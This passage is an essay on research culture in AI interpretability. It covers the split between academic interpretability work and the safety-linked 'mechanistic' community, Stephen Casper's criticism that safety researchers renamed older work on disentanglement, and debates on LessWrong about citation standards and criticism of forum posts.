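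Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the cultural meanings of "mechanistic" to two groups. Academics in language processing were already studying the internals of neural networks, and since 2018 they had met at BlackboxNLP, the workshop where *Mechanistic?* appeared. The "mechanistic" community developed separately, with close ties to AI safety. Many academics later adopted its label, partly because the newer community had become so prominent. If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, a reader's response to a post or paper may depend as much on which group produced it as on its format.

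Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made a harsher criticism from inside AI safety. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which he posted on the Alignment Forum in 2023, he argued that safety researchers who studied interpretability were too cut off from the rest of machine learning and had repeated or renamed existing research as a result. One of his examples was their interest in how a network packs several concepts into the same units, which he connected to an older academic literature on "disentanglement", or getting networks to keep concepts separate.

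A defender could answer that asking how an ordinary network packs concepts together is different from training a new network to keep them apart. That is a fair defense of the work's originality, but it doesn't excuse ignoring the older work, because knowing what others had tried could still save time. The steering dispute was similar: one side stressed how the method differed, and the other asked why readers had to work out the connection for themselves.

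Forum users had better answers to the charge that posts fall short of academic standards. One compared posting on LessWrong to submitting to a journal, which makes a comment about missing references part of the review, not proof that the system has failed. Another thought it silly to hold a forum to a journal's standards. But the comparison with a journal works only if qualified critics keep commenting. The commenter who supported Dan H warned that other experts had stopped raising such points, largely because of the responses they got. Dan H said he was "ganged up on" almost every time he brought up academic standards.

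Casper linked to the refusal post in October 2024, in an instalment of his series that asked whether mechanistic interpretability was about to become useful in practice. By 2026 the two groups were also publishing in the same places, the large machine learning conferences and their workshops. This makes them less likely to miss each other's work by accident, since a conference paper without a related work section would probably not get past reviewers. The forum has no such requirement, so a newcomer who posts there still depends on someone like Dan H to point out what is missing, and on other readers not to vote the comment down.
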